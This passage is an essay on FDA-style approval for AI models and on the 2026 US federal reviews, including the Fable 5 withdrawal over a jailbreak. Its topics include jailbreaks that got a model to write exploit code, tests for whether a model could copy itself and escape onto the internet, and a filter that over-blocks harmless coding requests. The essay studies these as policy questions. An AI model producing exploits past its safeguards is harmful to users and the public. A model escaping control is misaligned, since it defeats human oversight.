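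The FDA has already run into this problem. It generally treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so a company can often avoid the device rules by saying that its chatbot is for neither, even if people ask it about chest pain. In 2025 Gary Weissman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Llama 3 readily gave the kind of advice for which the FDA regulates software as a device, even when instructed not to.

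When an FDA advisory committee met to discuss generative AI in November 2024, the agency had authorized hundreds of AI devices but none that used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. This may partly reflect what companies had applied for, but the agency that invented this kind of approval had mostly used it for software with a narrow task, such as finding a tumor on a scan.

### What else an agency could approve

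The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications better than base models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on. A company selling a symptom checker would have to say what the checker does, and the agency could agree on a measure of success and run a trial. The developer of the base model would at least have to document the model and its training data, so that others could evaluate what they built with it. For dangers that spread across many applications, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

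This restores intended use, which is probably the most important part of the FDA model that the chatbot lacks. But it doesn't settle how to regulate the chatbot itself, because ChatGPT is a finished application whose purpose is no narrower than that of the underlying model. A company could also avoid a demanding review of its symptom checker by selling a general assistant and letting customers discover that it answers medical questions.

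Another option is to regulate uses and ignore technical features. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI instead required reports on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The AI Now Institute objects that the threshold excluded every system then in operation, and that risk depends heavily on where people use a system. A rule about hiring would apply to a biased screening tool whether it ran on a frontier model or a spreadsheet. Sector regulators could write such rules without agreeing on a definition of AI. However, the rules would do little to stop someone who uses a general chatbot to plan an attack, since that person won't declare a use. They could also leave an employer responsible for flaws that only the developer could find.

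The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view. The British institute interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, its term for large general-purpose models, with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. It judged the models to be at least as complex as those devices, with risks that could be as severe. It therefore wants premarket approval for the model itself, with audits by outside experts. Sector regulators would then review high-risk applications separately.

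Reviewing the base model could catch a flaw before thousands of products inherited it, while reviewing only the applications might not. But the Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that medical devices are not general-purpose and that the FDA mostly judges safety in narrow contexts. It says that defining the approval gate would take significant work, so what a model must prove remains open. It also says regulators may need more postmarket monitoring to catch unexpected capabilities. The FDA's record on postmarket follow-up is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

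An agency could also test for a list of dangerous capabilities instead of reviewing a model for its intended use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested this in 2023 Senate testimony quoted by the AI Now Institute. One of his examples was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a fuller approval scheme. It would cover only the largest AI projects and require approval before large-scale training and again before deployment.

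A list of capabilities gives the agency something definite to test, and it can cover dangerous uses that no maker would state as intended. It would also spare most software from review, as Tutt wanted. But Salvador himself counts reliable testing and deciding when a model is ready for release among the main difficulties. Tools that customers add later could give a model abilities it lacked during the test. A model could also pass every test on the list and still give bad advice about chest pain.

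The agency would also need a policy for models that have a listed dangerous capability. A model that can find security flaws is useful to the people who repair them as well as to criminals. The FDA approves some very toxic cancer drugs because it weighs their benefits against their harms, but a test for dangerous capabilities measures only the potential for harm.

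## The 2026 federal reviews of AI models: who judges, and in whose interest

In 2026 the US government moved from testing frontier models to restricting their release, because it feared people would use them to break into computer systems. It had no licensing law to rely on, yet in June officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch. Although the reviews didn't follow Tutt's plan, they test two objections to it in practice: that the government doesn't know enough to judge algorithms, and that the judges will end up serving the industry or the president instead of the public.

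### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which future models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He cited Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual cyber abilities, as an example. The Commerce Department already had a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the government's testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased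 models.

The technology industry resisted Hassett's idea, as did others in the White House, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Even the draft that Trump was due to sign on May 21 was voluntary for developers. He postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

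Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber skill. Developers of those models may then give the government early access and help it choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license, so it lacks the veto that was the most important element of Hassett's comparison.

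### Two launches that went wrong

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

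The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. This account comes mostly from Anthropic, and the government has not published a technical case to compare it with.

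In late June, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this should not become the long-term default. The full launch followed on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one.

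Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's August deadline and presented it to invited companies on August 4. They planned to show it only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

### A regulator run by the industry

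Technology leaders disliked these improvised interventions, and by July the administration was considering an alternative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

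A writer for Lawfare proposed the idea in April, Google adopted a version in June, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own in July. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft order to create it stalled.

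By December 2026, Hassett's mandatory approval had not become policy. The makers of Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 had long since released them and moved on to newer models. The June order had produced a framework that outsiders couldn't read, and the FINRA-style body remained a plan. All of this differs from what Tutt proposed.

| | Tutt's agency | The 2026 reviews | The FINRA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|
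| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An executive order, plus export controls in one case | A draft executive order |
| Evidence | Trials designed with the agency | A classified cyber benchmark and private tests | Tests for a list of dangerous capabilities |
| Standard | Published | Secret | Still to be written |
| Power to block a release | Yes, for selected algorithms | None under the order | None at first, then a condition of US sale |

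### Who knows enough to judge?

Tutt argues for a single agency largely because it would pool scarce expertise. New and Castro doubt that a new agency could hire the experts or match the sector regulators' knowledge of their fields.

O'Brien, writing in 2022, cites a machine-learning failure that an existing agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, was able to explain without an algorithm agency. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The board also faulted the operator, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's weak safety culture.

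That is good evidence that sector experts can explain an accident, and it weakens Tutt's claim that nobody could trace the cause. It is weaker evidence about approval, because the board works after a crash and cannot license a car or take one off the road. Its investigators also needed Uber's data.

In their R Street Institute paper on the 2023 licensing proposals, Thierer and Chilson accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, and that gathering it in one place might help a little. But they think existing agencies already have the policy knowledge needed to decide how to regulate AI in policing or music, and they see little to gain from pooling it. They argue that an agency covering every use would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

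Alicia Solow-Niederman's objection in *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies both to relying on sector regulators and to creating a new agency. If private firms hold the resources and the technical knowledge, either approach will fall short, because reorganizing the government does not by itself give officials the data, computing power or staff that the firms have.

Government testers had become much more capable by late 2026, at least in cybersecurity. That December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so it doesn't show how they would do against a well-guarded company. Still, New and Castro's hiring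 problem evidently didn't prevent a government body from building a demanding test, running it on leading models and disclosing its own mistake. Tutt's pooling argument looks right for this kind of work, since a model that can break into a hospital's network can probably break into a bank's.

Solow-Niederman's objection holds up better. The Council on Foreign Relations piece, whose authors include two former government AI officials, points out that companies decide whether testers see their models, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic has promised the government computing power for its tests and staff to work beside its evaluators. Those offers are useful, but they also show how much the government lacks. The US and UK governments helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but a private company, Amazon, later found the jailbreak.

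Judging how serious the jailbreak was was also harder than finding it. Officials had to decide whether it justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and there was no agreed scale for this. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. The company is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These companies may well be the best qualified to write it, but a regulator would use it to judge their own products.

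### Capture

Thierer and Chilson think a specialized AI agency would carry a high risk of capture. Incumbents help design the rules, and they can accept costly ones if the burden on their rivals is greater. Suppose a review costs every developer $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on the review, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. The incumbent might support the review even if it did nothing for safety. They argue that the agency has its own reason to cooperate, because it shares the industry's interest in not being disrupted by something new.

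Tutt's reply that states are also subject to capture works only against critics who would leave regulation to the states. Thierer and Chilson would mostly rely on markets, courts and existing federal agencies, so the reply doesn't apply to them.

His other reply, that agencies with overlapping powers are harder to capture than one, fits the 2026 arrangement quite well. The June order divides the work among the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, with advice from Commerce and White House officials. The industry still had influence. It helped get the first signing postponed, and the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order. But the government then took Anthropic's best models off the market three days after launch. A captured regulator would be unlikely to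 do that to a leading company, although it might do it to benefit another. Nothing public shows that Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic, wanted the models withdrawn.

Overlap between agencies also causes problems. Officials have argued over which agency should review the models, and they reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). If several agencies share the work but none publishes anything, outsiders will struggle to tell whether any has been captured.

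The secrecy also worries smaller developers. Critics quoted in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* warn that Washington may be giving some companies a head start. A company that hasn't seen a test cannot prepare for it or make an informed choice about volunteering. But the evidence that the largest labs wrote the rules is mixed. The order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers", yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the August briefing.

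The companies have made their own proposals for federal oversight. OpenAI wants Congress to copy recent state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, into federal law and then bar the states from regulating further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It also wants a stronger CAISI. Google favors the FINRA model. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

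A company that sincerely feared its product would also ask for rules, so these positions don't prove bad faith. OpenAI's plan is awkward for Tutt, who also hoped federal law would replace fifty state standards. Removing the states would spare companies conflicting rules, but it would also remove the overlapping regulators that he thought would make capture harder. The FINRA plan has a more direct conflict of interest because the industry would pay its own examiners. The Council on Foreign Relations piece compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. It proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not fund whoever defines "safe".

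The 2026 record so far contains more evidence that large companies will try to shape the rules than that the rules have kept rivals out. The known delays affected Anthropic and OpenAI, two market leaders. That could change if review became mandatory and covered smaller developers.

### An agency the president can't control

Tutt chose the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as his template because Congress had created it to take over powers scattered among many regulators. In 2017 its structure also gave it independence from the president and Congress. A single director served a five-year term, and the president could fire the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bureau drew its money from the Federal Reserve, so it did not have to ask Congress for a budget each year.

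In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that the director's protection from being fired was unconstitutional, and a year later it applied the same reasoning to the head of the federal housing finance agency. Congress could replace the single director with a commission, but commissioners' protection has also become less secure. In 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of two federal boards while their lawsuits continued, and it agreed to reconsider the 1935 precedent that protected such officials. The bureau's funding survived a legal challenge in 2024, but this did not keep the bureau independent. In February 2025 its acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work.

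A defender of Tutt can reply that the FDA never had this protection. Its commissioner serves at the president's pleasure, and it is mainly the statute, the career scientists and the courts that limit political interference. Tutt's agency could work the same way. It would be less independent than he could have expected in 2017, but it would still have to follow a law and justify its decisions, which are far tighter constraints than officials faced in June 2026.

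Self-regulation looks like another way to make the reviewers more independent of the White House. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the president controls. But the FINRA model has constitutional problems of its own. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before SEC review. An AI body that could keep a model off the US market would have similar power. If the SEC reviewed every refusal, companies would face much of the delay that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. They would also be subject to presidential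 influence again, since Trump in 2025 ordered independent agencies, including the SEC, to send their major rules to the White House for review.

### Worse than an FDA?

In July 2026 the Cato Institute argued that the White House had created a licensing system in disguise, and that this might be worse than an FDA for AI. Cato considers FDA-style approval too burdensome for a fast-moving technology and open to political abuse. But the FDA has to work within a statute and tie its decisions to specific risks, and companies can contest those decisions. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over a standard it had never seen, after officials used a power nobody in the industry had expected.

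Cato also infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case doesn't show this, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch. But cooperating didn't protect Anthropic, which is almost as bad for a company planning a release.

The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy, because publishing every cyber test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. The government could still publish the capabilities it tests for, the level that counts as too dangerous and a summary of its reasons, much as the FDA explains its decisions without releasing a company's trade secrets. The need for speed is a better defense of what happened in June. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, a long hearing would have been the wrong response. An emergency power with a short time limit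 and a prompt review would let officials act quickly in such cases.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026. He and Cato both want something more formal than the current reviews, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. FDA-style approval puts the burden on the company, while Cato wants Congress to set narrow rules for significant risks and firmly limit the regulators.

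Either system would need a standard for judging jailbreaks, and none existed in June. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. An agency on Hinton's model would have to decide which jailbreaks to tolerate in return for an AI model's benefits. A court reviewing a ban under Cato's rules would need a similar standard to decide whether the risk was significant.
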